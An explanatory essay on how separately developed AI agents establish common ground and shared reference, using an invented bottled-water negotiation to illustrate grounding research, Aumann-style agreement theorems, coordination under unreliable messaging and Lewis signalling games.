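# How Separately Trained AI Agents Come to Mean the Same Thing

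## What shared reference and common ground mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders, writing code or booking freight. Agents mostly deal with each other in ordinary language, which works only if they connect the words to the same things. Reference is the philosophical term for the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out, called the referent. Common ground is what all the parties to a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. Agents that come from different developers and draw on different private records may lack shared reference or common ground without any outward sign.

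Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on 100 cases of bottled water at $30 a case. A case is 24 bottles in the buyer's records but 12 in the supplier's. The buyer's agent therefore expects 2,400 bottles at $1.25 each, while the supplier will ship 1,200 at $2.50 each. Both order records show 100 cases for a total of $3,000, so the mismatch will go unnoticed until someone counts the bottles.

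That failure is about what a word means, but the same two agents could also fail to agree on which object they are discussing. Suppose the buyer's agent asks for "the blue one". In the buyer's catalogue the still water has a blue label, but the supplier has since moved the blue label to the sparkling water. The agents pick out different products even though they mean the same thing by "blue".

They could also fail because one agent has a fact wrong. Last month the supplier raised its list price from $32 to $35, but the notice never reached the buyer's records. The agents agree that the next order will cost 10 percent less than list. The buyer's agent budgets $28.80 a case and the supplier's agent will invoice $31.50, even though both mean the same thing by "list price" and are discussing the same product. A glossary would fix the problem with "case" but not the problems with the label or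 the price.

### Common ground

Most later work starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition. In *Common Ground* (2002), a proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, whether because one believes it or for some other reason. Common knowledge is stricter because it requires knowledge at every step. The literature also uses "mutual belief", "joint acceptance" and other near-synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* calls this variety of terms mostly harmless but liable to confuse when several theories are discussed together.

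Starting from acceptance suits software agents, because an agent's orders and invoices show what it treats as true, whether or not it believes anything. The higher layers, meaning what each agent takes the other to accept, are harder to infer from behaviour, but they matter. Suppose the price notice did reach the buyer's agent. Both agents then have the information, but it isn't common ground if the supplier's agent has no record that the notice arrived.

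Stalnaker models common ground with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The worlds in which everything the parties presuppose is true form the context set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains that when one party asserts something and the other accepts it, what was asserted joins the common ground, and the worlds where it is false drop out of the context set.

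Each party, though, works from its own estimate of the context set. In the simple case where common ground is just common belief, Stalnaker shows that the true context set is the union of these estimates. Suppose the buyer's agent takes a case to hold 24 bottles and the supplier's agent takes it to hold 12. Let B be the set of worlds that the buyer's agent treats as open, and S the set that the supplier's agent treats as open. The context set, B ∪ S, contains both 24-bottle and 12-bottle worlds, so no bottle count is common ground, even though each agent treats the count as settled. Accepting "100 cases at $30" rules out some worlds in both B and S, but the cases still hold 24 bottles in every remaining world in B and 12 in every remaining world in S.

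Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and observes that all of them may fail to notice. When something is not common belief, it doesn't follow that the parties commonly believe that it isn't. The two agents do not commonly believe that a case holds 24 bottles, but the buyer's agent thinks they do.

Some defects in common ground are noticed, and some of those are harmless. Suppose Alice tells Bob that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the man has Perrier in his cocktail glass. Bob can let the mistake pass because the description has already led him to the right man. It is a bigger problem if Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob can tell that Alice thinks one woman is the obvious referent, but not which one, so he has to ask. "The blue one" is worse than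 either example because each agent finds exactly one product that fits, so neither has a reason to ask.

### Grounding

Speakers add to their common ground through a process that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call grounding, in which partners exchange evidence to establish that one has understood the other. *Grounding in Communication* (1991) divides every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, speaker A presents an utterance to partner B, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will conclude from it that B has understood. The aim is a mutual belief that B has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

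How well agents need to understand each other depends on their purpose. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, describe a range from air traffic control, where the criterion could be perfect accuracy, to small talk in a checkout line. A $3,000 order calls for a standard closer to that of air traffic control.

Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states that B may be in: B didn't notice the utterance, noticed it, heard it correctly, or understood what A meant. When people talk on a bad telephone line, communication can fail at any of these steps. Programs that exchange text normally receive each message exactly as it was sent. In the bottle case, the message was received correctly but misunderstood, which a delivery receipt would not reveal.

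Speakers and listeners also establish reference together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same twelve abstract tangram figures. In each of six rounds, one student, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in a given order. Directors needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure in the first round, but only 8 words and about one turn by the sixth. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

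The short label works because of the pair's shared history, so a stranger joining at round six would have to guess what it meant. Zeng and colleagues use the established term "conceptual pact" for such a temporary agreement between partners, as distinct from a convention, which a whole language community follows. They add that the text language models train on captures conventional word meanings rather than pacts, so a model would have to form pacts during the conversation.

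*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), a study of negotiating agents, makes a related distinction between static and dynamic grounding. Static grounding ties language to a fixed outside context, such as an image or a database. In dynamic grounding, the parties work out meaning over several turns. Using a product table that both companies consult would be static grounding, while asking "24 to a case?" would be dynamic.

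### Why "agreed" is weak evidence

According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a next turn that makes sense as a reply, or continued attention. They do not just assume that everybody has understood if nobody complains. Clark and Brennan also consider that assumption a poor policy, because it would have people accept a good deal on little justification. Even positive evidence can mislead. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who carries on signals that they believe they have understood, but they may be wrong.

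"Agreed" from the buyer's agent is evidence of this sort. The agent would send the same word whether its records gave 12 bottles to a case or 24, so the supplier cannot tell from the reply which case size the agent is using. A more polished acceptance wouldn't help, because a language model can write one equally fluently on either reading.

The best check depends on what might have gone wrong. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan describe, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time. This is the right check for digits, but it would be useless for the bottles, since an agent could misunderstand "100 cases at $30" and still repeat it word for word. Clark and Brennan also list a technique for checking references, which is to describe the same thing in a different way. A reply such as "So that's 2,400 bottles at $1.25" would expose the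 misunderstanding in one turn.

The best counts of how often apparent agreement hides different referents come from human conversation. In the 128 recorded dialogues of the HCRC MapTask, one participant guides another along a route, and neither can see the other's slightly different map. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label 13,077 referring expressions with the landmark the speaker meant and the landmark the listener understood. In 1.8 percent of cases, the two landmarks differed but both participants seemed satisfied. The rate rose to 12 percent for landmarks that appeared twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's. For example, the guide says "the parked van" and the follower, who sees only one van, acknowledges, but they mean different vans. The rate was 0.2 percent for landmarks that were identical on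 both maps.

The overall figure of 1.8 percent is uncertain, because a human check of 504 expressions found at least one labelling error in 5.6 percent of them. GPT-5 could also see both maps, and in one dialogue it missed a misalignment that lasted nearly half the conversation. The difference between 12 percent and 0.2 percent is much too large to raise the same concern. People rarely misunderstand each other for long when their information matches, but they do so far more often when each has a private reason to think that only one thing fits.

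Language models can also wrongly conclude that two people in a conversation mean the same thing. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) gave the same dialogues to five small open models that read images as well as text, from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, and asked whether the two speakers had the same landmark in mind. From the dialogue alone, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 59 percent of the matches and 68 percent of the mismatches. When it was also given both speakers' maps, it recognised 82 percent of the matches but 52 percent of the mismatches.

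Written descriptions of the maps had almost the same effect. Blank images and unrelated maps made the model more likely to deny a match. The relevant map content therefore misled the model, which treated what the speakers could have shared as something they had established. The other four models showed this pattern to varying degrees. All five judged conversations between others, answering yes or no without written reasoning, and their answers were scored against GPT-5's labels. The result therefore identifies a kind of error but doesn't show how often current agents make it in their own negotiations.

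### A taxonomy of misunderstandings

This error fits into the broader classification in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), which merges accounts from nine fields, including information theory and conversation analysis, into eleven mechanisms. These mechanisms operate at eight points between forming an intention and repairing a misunderstanding.

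Let M be the meaning the speaker sought to convey and M̂ the meaning the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding exists when d(M, M̂) ≥ τ, where d measures how far apart the two are for the task at hand and τ is the point at which the listener would act, commit or conclude differently. A difference of 1,200 bottles reaches that threshold, but a difference over the colour of the cardboard presumably doesn't. The definition doesn't require either agent to notice, so two agents can misunderstand each other indefinitely without finding out.

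The invented failures fit in without much forcing:

- "Case" is encoding ambiguity: the expression allows more than one reading, and the listener selects one that the speaker did not intend.
- "The blue one" is referential misalignment, in which the parties connect one expression to different things.
- The price change involves presupposition mismatch, since the offer assumes something the buyer's agent does not have on record. It also involves common-ground overestimation, because the supplier's agent proceeds as though the news were shared.

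Repair means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during the exchange. It has its own entry because a failure of repair lets an existing divergence go unnoticed rather than creating a new one. All three invented failures do damage only if repair also fails.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, one could equally say that each agent overestimated the common ground about "case". Abbaschian built the scheme by synthesizing existing literature and describes its functional roles as "theoretical assignments rather than measured frequencies", so a company cannot use it to predict which failure will occur most often. Sorting failures by whether the parties differ on a word, an object or a fact is cruder but easier to apply to a transcript.

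### Where the differences come from

Agents can start a conversation with different data for several reasons. Their training text may differ. A model that read mostly one country's wholesale catalogues, for example, may learn that country's case sizes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models settled on different meanings for the same term, though it focuses mainly on how this affects human users. Training dates may also differ, so that one model's text ends before the supplier moved the blue label. Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, can teach a model one firm's usage.

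Agents may also differ in their private context, which consists of the records, instructions and retrieved documents they consult while they work. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), an analysis of agents' messaging protocols, finds that these protocols often leave each agent to work out meanings from its own model and stored information. Two agents may then apply different definitions of "high-risk" or "non-performing loan" to the same facts. Finally, an agent may treat a pact it made with one partner about what a term means as a general convention, and so ask a new supplier for "the usual".

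A bottle count of 24 could come from any of the five, and the transcript would look the same, but the remedy would depend on which one it was. An agent can send its partner a record or quote an instruction, whereas what it absorbed in training is spread through the model's parameters and may show only in how it uses a word. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) warns that the resulting risks "are invisible until something goes wrong" and proposes testing terms against shared observable events before agents rely on them.

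### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers use very different methods to study whether agents can overcome these differences, and people often quote a result from one method as if it came from another.

- Theorems, including those about David Lewis's signalling game, establish what follows for any agents that meet the stated assumptions. They can't establish that real agents meet them.
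- Simulations show that simple learners can arrive at a shared code, and under what conditions. Language models start out with a language already, so the result may not carry over.
- Tests of vocabulary-matching methods count how many correspondences a method gets right against an answer key. Two companies in a negotiation have no key.
- Measurements of trained models show how far their concepts or word use already coincide, but not whether the models would catch a mismatch in conversation.
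- Experiments on pairs of models can isolate a cause. Yao and colleagues first confirmed that each model could solve their allocation problems alone with full information, so the pairs' failures could not be put down to weak individual reasoning. Such findings hold for the models tested, most of which have successors by now, and say little about frequency outside the laboratory.
- Records of working agents show that failures happen in real use and sometimes what they cost. They seldom settle the cause, and they leave out every misunderstanding that nobody noticed.

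## Theorems on common knowledge and agreement

Theorems about agreement mostly concern common knowledge, which is stricter than common ground. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists model common knowledge with a set of possible worlds, called states, and a partition for each agent that divides the states into cells. An agent knows which cell contains the true state but cannot distinguish between the states in that cell.

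Suppose a bottle of water came from one of nine production batches, all equally likely. The buyer's agent can learn from the label only whether the batch was 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The supplier's agent can learn from the dispatch log only whether it was 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The bottle came from batch 1, so the buyer's agent knows the batch is one of 1–3 and the supplier's agent knows it is one of 1–4.

Let Hᵢ(ω) be agent i's cell at state ω. An event is a set of states, and agent i knows the event E at ω if Hᵢ(ω) ⊆ E, meaning that E holds in every state the agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) then defines common knowledge in levels. K¹(E) is the set of states in which every agent knows E, K²(E) is the set in which every agent knows K¹(E), and so on. E is common knowledge at ω if ω belongs to Kᵐ(E) for every m.

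The game theorist Robert Aumann found an equivalent test that avoids checking infinitely many levels. E is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that can be reached from the true state by a chain of steps, where each step goes from one state to another that some agent cannot distinguish from it. In the batch example, both agents know that the batch is one of 1–4. But the supplier's agent cannot rule out batch 4, and at batch 4 the buyer's agent would think 5 and 6 possible, so the supplier's agent doesn't know that the buyer's agent knows this. One chain runs from 1 to 4 to 6 to 7 to 9, and others reach the remaining batches, so the agents' common knowledge doesn't rule out any batch.

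A public announcement can change this even when everyone already knows what is announced. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each sees only the other's forehead, so both already know that at least one child is muddy. Their father says so aloud and asks whether either can prove they are muddy. Both answer no. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way. Without the father's remark, Alice would have learned nothing from Bob's "no". Telling each child privately would not have helped, because neither would know that the other had heard.

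Halpern and Moses describe two ways a group can gain common knowledge, both taken from earlier work by Clark and Marshall. One is to belong to the same community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. The other is to be present together at an event. In software, the counterpart of community membership is information that designers build into every participant beforehand, and separately trained agents have less of this than processors configured by one firm. Being present together has no obvious counterpart when agents can only send messages. Common knowledge also matters for reference, because a speaker who says "the president" arguably assumes common knowledge of who that is.

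### Messages that may not arrive

The coordinated attack problem shows the difficulty with messages. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will, and neither plans to attack if no messages arrive.

No finite exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some protocol guaranteed one after a certain number of delivered messages, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since the protocol guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must also attack without that message. One fewer message would then have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.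 The number can't be zero either, because with no messages the generals have no plan to attack.

Halpern and Moses prove that generals following a correct protocol would have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attacked. They also prove that, when delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge even if no messages had arrived. For example, if every agent can read the same clock, it can become common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but no message can make a new delivery date common knowledge.

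Guaranteed delivery doesn't ensure common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and carries no time stamp. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the recipient has the message. The recipient doesn't know which delay occurred, so the sender must wait another second to be sure that the recipient knows that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes one more second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it.

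*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that having many levels of mutual knowledge need not work nearly as well as having all of them. The version below takes its probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* and uses invented payoffs.

A supplier's agent and a buyer's agent normally arrange deliveries for Monday. With probability 0.49 the depot is also open on Sunday, which would suit both firms better, but only the supplier's agent learns whether it is. If both agents choose the best available day, each gains 1. An agent that chooses Sunday when the depot is closed, or when the other has chosen Monday, loses 2. In all other cases, an agent gains 0. If the depot is open, the firms' mail systems automatically exchange messages. The supplier's system sends the first, the buyer's system confirms it, the supplier's system confirms the confirmation,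 and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing.

- If the depot is closed, the supplier's agent chooses Monday.
- A buyer's agent that has received nothing faces two possibilities. The depot is closed (probability 0.51), or it is open and the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The depot is 99 percent likely to be closed, so this agent also chooses Monday.
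- A supplier's agent that has sent one message and had no confirmation knows that the depot is open. Either its message went missing (0.01) or the confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and then the buyer's agent is staying with Monday. Choosing Sunday would pay at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. Monday pays 0.
- A buyer's agent that has received one message, but no reply to its confirmation, faces the same odds one step further along. It chooses Monday as well.

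The same argument applies at every step, so both agents choose Monday no matter how many messages get through. When the depot is open, an average of 99 messages get through. If it were common knowledge that the depot was open, the agents could safely choose Sunday.

This result depends on the size of the penalty for choosing Sunday alone. If the penalty were only 0.5, a 49.75 percent chance that the other agent would choose Sunday would be enough to justify choosing it, and the argument would stop. The automatic confirmations also make coordination harder. If the supplier's system sent one message and nobody confirmed it, the supplier's agent could choose Sunday and expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and a buyer's agent that received the message could safely choose Sunday too. The two agents would then coordinate 99 times in 100 when the depot is open. Halpern and Moses likewise point out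 that generals can have a protocol under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will.

They also define weaker states of knowledge that suffice for many practical purposes:

- In ε-common knowledge, the agents all come to know a fact within ε seconds of each other. Databases manage with something similar. Different sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, and their records disagree in between.
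- In eventual common knowledge, every agent learns the fact sooner or later, which is enough if nothing depends on when they act.
- In timestamped common knowledge, every agent knows the fact when its own clock reads a stated time. An order that says "in force from 17:00" can achieve this if delivery before 17:00 is certain.

Messages can create these states only if delivery is reliable enough. Halpern and Moses prove that if a channel may drop any message, no protocol can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too. But if processors share a memory and everything they know comes from it, whatever one knows is common knowledge among them.

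Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense. *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that it never occurs in the real world and matters less than people suppose. David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis, treated the levels as a chain of implications, so people needn't think through each one. The dispute matters little to two firms arranging a delivery, since they can rely on a clock time and accept a small risk of failure.

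But all these results are about whether a message arrived. They assume that the generals agree on what "dawn" means and that everybody in the muddy children puzzle understands "mud".

### The agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem is about opinions rather than actions. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before receiving its own evidence, and its posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to disagree* that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The agents can have different evidence, and neither needs to know what the other's evidence is.

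For the proof, let M be the set of states that chains from the true state can reach. If agent 1's posterior for E is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in each of agent 1's cells within M. Those cells together make up M, so P(E | M) is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to agent 2's cells gives P(E | M) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

The last step works only because P and E are the same on both sides. P is the common prior, and E is the event, taken to be the same set of states for both agents. The theorem also assumes that each agent updates its probabilities correctly and that the partitions are common knowledge, so each agent knows what evidence the other would have in every state.

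Agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Suppose that only batches 3 and 4 fail a quality test, which makes them "substandard", and that the true batch is 1. The buyer's agent gives a probability of 1/3 that the bottle is substandard, because one of batches 1–3 failed. The supplier's agent gives 1/2, because two of batches 1–4 failed. Each can work out the other's number without exchanging messages, because the supplier's agent would give 1/2 at any of batches 1–3 and the buyer's agent would give 1/3 at any of batches 1–4. They therefore know that they disagree, but this violates no theorem because the numbers aren't common knowledge. The supplier's agent can't rule out batch 4, where the buyer's agent would not know whether the supplier's number was 1/2 or 0.

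### One word for two events

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how agents can resolve such a disagreement. They take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on what the other has said. If the priors match and the partitions are finite, the announcements must eventually agree. In the batch example, the announcements go as follows.

| Announcement | Speaker | Probability | Batches not publicly ruled out |
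|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer's agent | 1/3 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Supplier's agent | 1/2 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Buyer's agent | 1/3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Supplier's agent | 1/3 | 1–3 |

When the buyer's agent first says 1/3, it rules out batches 7–9, for which it would have said 0. When the supplier's agent then says 1/2, it rules out batches 5 and 6 for the same reason. The listener learns nothing new about the batch from either announcement, but like the father's remark, the announcements make public what each agent knew privately. If the batch were 4, the buyer's agent would now know this and say 1. It says 1/3 again, which rules out batch 4, so the supplier's agent lowers its probability to 1/3.

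Now suppose that the two firms use different quality tests. The buyer's agent still uses "substandard" for batches 3 and 4, but the supplier's agent uses it for 2 and 4. Each assumes that the other means the same thing. The buyer's agent begins with 1/3. The supplier's agent again rules out 7–9, because one of batches 1–3 and one of 4–6 are also substandard on its own test. It answers 1/2, since two of batches 1–4 are substandard. When the buyer's agent repeats 1/3, the supplier's agent rules out batch 4 and also says 1/3, because of the three batches left, only batch 2 is substandard on its test.

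The announcements are identical, whichever of the nine batches the bottle came from. Neither agent's evidence ever separates batch 2 from batch 3, so swapping them doesn't change any of the probabilities. Sharing the label and the dispatch log wouldn't help, because together they only narrow the batch down to 1–3. The agents end up agreeing on a probability of 1/3 for two different events. If the bottle had come from batch 2, the supplier's agent would be right to call it substandard and the buyer's agent would be right to deny it. Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents are referring to the same event, and it gives them no way to check whether they are.

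Agents can detect some mismatches. Suppose that only batch 4 fails the supplier's test. The supplier's agent now takes the opening 1/3 to mean that the batch is one of 4–6, because under the supplier's test the buyer's agent would have announced 0 for any other batch. Combining this with its log, the supplier's agent wrongly concludes that the batch is 4 and announces 1. The buyer's agent expected 1/2, so it can tell that something is wrong, but not what.

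One could reply that meanings are facts too, and belong in the description of a state. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, makes this argument. He says a common prior would assign common probabilities to every way of parsing an ambiguous sentence. Each state would then specify both the batch and what each agent means by "substandard", and the theorem would apply to an event such as "the bottle fails the buyer's test". This works for an agent that gives the second meaning some probability from the start. The four announcements still wouldn't reveal which meaning its partner has, because they are the same under both, but the agent would know that it was unsure and could ask. An agent that never considered the second meaning would have no reason to ask.

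Even when agents consider the same event, they can agree on its probability without pooling what they know. Suppose two agents each see one of two fair coins, with neither seeing the other's, and the event is that the coins match. Both announce 1/2, so neither learns anything from the other, although together they have enough information to know whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare in their model, where a listener can almost always infer the speaker's evidence from the announced number. This requires the listener to know exactly which evidence would produce which number. People and language models can rarely infer each other's evidence so precisely, and experiments on hidden profiles test how well groups pool scattered facts in practice.

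An outsider can't tell from the probabilities alone whether two agents reasoned well, let alone whether they meant the same event. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could come from two perfectly rational agents with a common prior. For example, two such agents could both say 1/4 for four turns and then jump to 3/4. The only restriction is that when one agent claims certainty, the other must agree at once.

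### How many messages agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any chosen number of steps, two agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for that long before agreeing. Real agents might therefore disagree simply because agreement takes too long. Aaronson initially conjectured this, but *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proved otherwise. Two agents with a common prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε on the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ. Agreeing within 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes on the order of 2,000 messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know, and messages of two bits each are enough.

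The reason is that a Bayesian speaker should expect the listener's new estimate to match her own, on average. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice says 90 percent. Alice should expect Bob to move to 90 percent on average, because he will combine her evidence with his own and she has no reason to expect his evidence to push the result either way. After each message, the listener's new estimate therefore equals the speaker's plus a correction that averages zero. If the correction exceeds ε with probability δ or more, the average squared estimate rises by at least δε². That average can never exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

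With N agents passing messages around a network, the bound becomes Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of links between any two of them. Aaronson gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power could follow, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. He also notes that if the agents don't know each other's partitions, "messages between them are useless". Like Aumann, he solves this by making each agent's partition part of the state of the world. That would be hard to do for two language models, because nobody can list what each model would believe in every possible situation.

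*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) obtains bounds like Aaronson's without requiring perfect Bayesians with a common prior. Instead, each party must be calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, even among cases picked out by what the other party said. The paper also extends the bounds from a single number to predictions in many dimensions. Developers can test and train for calibration, which makes these results much closer to real systems, but they need a record of outcomes to score predictions against. If the buyer's agent learned from the buyer's quality tests and the supplier's agent from the supplier's, both could be well calibrated on their own records and still mean different things by "substandard".

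*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) has agents announce the action they expect to be best instead of a probability. It proves that this works under strictly weaker assumptions about how the agents' information fits together than earlier protocols made. Its guarantee is about how good the chosen action is. But the agents still need a shared list of actions, and in the bottle example "order 100 cases" would appear on both agents' lists.

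Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers many agents who must approximately agree on many objectives at once. It proves a lower bound on the communication they need, which grows with the number of agents and the number of objectives, however capable the agents are.

### Different evidence, different priors, different states

The agreement theorem works well for cases where agents have different evidence. In the bottle negotiation, only the supplier's agent knew of the new list price. If both agents had started from the same prior and meant the same thing by "list price", exchanging estimates would have led them to the same estimate.

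Suppose instead that the agents have different priors. Both know that the batch is 1, 2 or 3, and both use "substandard" to mean batches 3 and 4. The buyer's agent considers the three batches equally likely, so it reports a 1/3 probability that the batch is substandard. The supplier's agent considers batch 3 twice as likely as either of the others, so it reports 1/2. They can make both numbers common knowledge and still disagree, because neither has any evidence left to share.

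*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) studies "common knowledge trade", in which agents' expectations of an asset's value are common knowledge but differ. It shows that a condition on what the agents can verify, "threshold verifiability", is necessary and sufficient to rule out such trade whatever the agents' priors. If the condition fails, infinitely many combinations of priors allow it. In the batch example, a laboratory report identifying the batch would end the disagreement without changing either prior.

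Economists have long argued over whether to assume a common prior. The main argument in favour is that differences in opinion should come only from differences in information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this merely restates the assumption. Aaronson argues that if two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teaching was evidence. Tracing differences back further in this way raises the question of whether they could be encoded in DNA.

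In practice, it makes more sense to treat differences in language models' training as different priors and their private records as different evidence. One could instead treat everything in a model's training text as evidence and imagine a common prior from before training, so that two models' disagreements would come from different evidence. This makes the regress easier to picture but no easier to use, because each model would have to know what the other would have concluded from every possible training set, and neither can even list what its own training taught it. Theorems on coding with unequal priors therefore start from different priors and address how much longer messages must be.

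An agent may also be unaware of a possibility, meaning that no state it can conceive of includes it. This differs from giving the possibility a probability of zero, because an agent that is certain a case never holds 12 bottles can still understand the question, while an unaware agent has never thought of it. Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that ordinary partitions can't represent unawareness, which led Heifetz, Meier and Schipper to propose a model in 2006 where agents can have state spaces of different detail.

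Agreement is more robust in that model than one might expect. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade*, define a common prior for agents who are aware of different things and prove a version of Aumann's theorem for them. A common prior no longer rules out speculative trade, in which both sides expect to gain only because their opinions differ, in every state. But the agents still can't have common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) reaches a less reassuring result with a different model. In its example, which has only five equally likely states, two agents with a common prior can still trade speculatively.

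The version of Aumann's theorem that still holds applies to events that both agents are aware of, so it can't help with a distinction that one of them lacks. *Partial Awareness* (2018) describes a buyer who wants one type of quantum computer and not another, but can't express the difference. A buyer who was merely uncertain could demand a contract that guaranteed the right type, but this buyer can't write that contract, and the seller has no incentive to volunteer the information. Similarly, the buyer's agent in the bottle negotiation could protect itself by adding "24 bottles to a case" to the order, but only if it could conceive of a case holding any other number.

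## Theorems on communicating without a shared code

The agreement theorems assume that an announcement means the same thing to both agents. David Lewis dropped that assumption in *Convention* (1969), where he used a game to show how signals can acquire meanings that nobody agreed on in advance. A sender sees which of n states the world is in and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of n acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

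In a perfect code, which Lewis called a signalling system, each state has its own signal and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. The sender can use any of the n signals for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, so there are n! perfect codes. All of them work equally well. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *Signals* that they are the only evolutionarily stable strategies in this game, which means a population using one of them would resist a few newcomers using anything else. Two populations could therefore settle on different codes, and neither would have a reason to switch until they met.

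### A sender from one pair and a receiver from another

Suppose a buyer's agent and its usual supplier have settled on the signals A, B and C for still, sparkling and flavoured water. The buyer's agent then orders from a new supplier, whose agent learned a perfect code with somebody else. With three products, the new agent could be using any of 3! = 6 codes.

| Receiver's meaning of A | of B | of C | Correct deliveries |
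|---|---|---|---|
| still | sparkling | flavoured | 3 of 3 |
| still | flavoured | sparkling | 1 of 3 |
| flavoured | sparkling | still | 1 of 3 |
| sparkling | still | flavoured | 1 of 3 |
| sparkling | flavoured | still | 0 of 3 |
| flavoured | still | sparkling | 0 of 3 |

If all six codes are equally likely, the average is 6 correct deliveries out of 18, or one in three. For any n, a receiver with a random code is equally likely to attach any of the n acts to the sender's signal, so its chance of success is 1/n, the same as if it ignored the signal and guessed. The chance that the two codes match completely is 1/n!, which for ten products is about one in 3.6 million.

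Separately trained language models learn from overlapping text, so they should do far better than 1/n on ordinary words. The calculation fits private codes better, such as those that simulated neural agents invent from scratch, or a label like "the ice skater" that only one pair of people has used.

### Whether successful use fixes reference

The buyer's agent could learn the new supplier's code by watching the deliveries. Once it had seen what arrived for A and for B, it would know what C meant. But this works only because both agents recognise the same three products. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine considered a case where nothing guarantees that both sides recognise the same things. A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached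 rabbit parts, so "gavagai" could mean those instead.

Pointing can't separate the two readings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which native expression means "the same as". A rival linguist who preferred "rabbit part" could translate that expression as "part of the same animal as" and expect the same answers. Quine concluded that two translation manuals can fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

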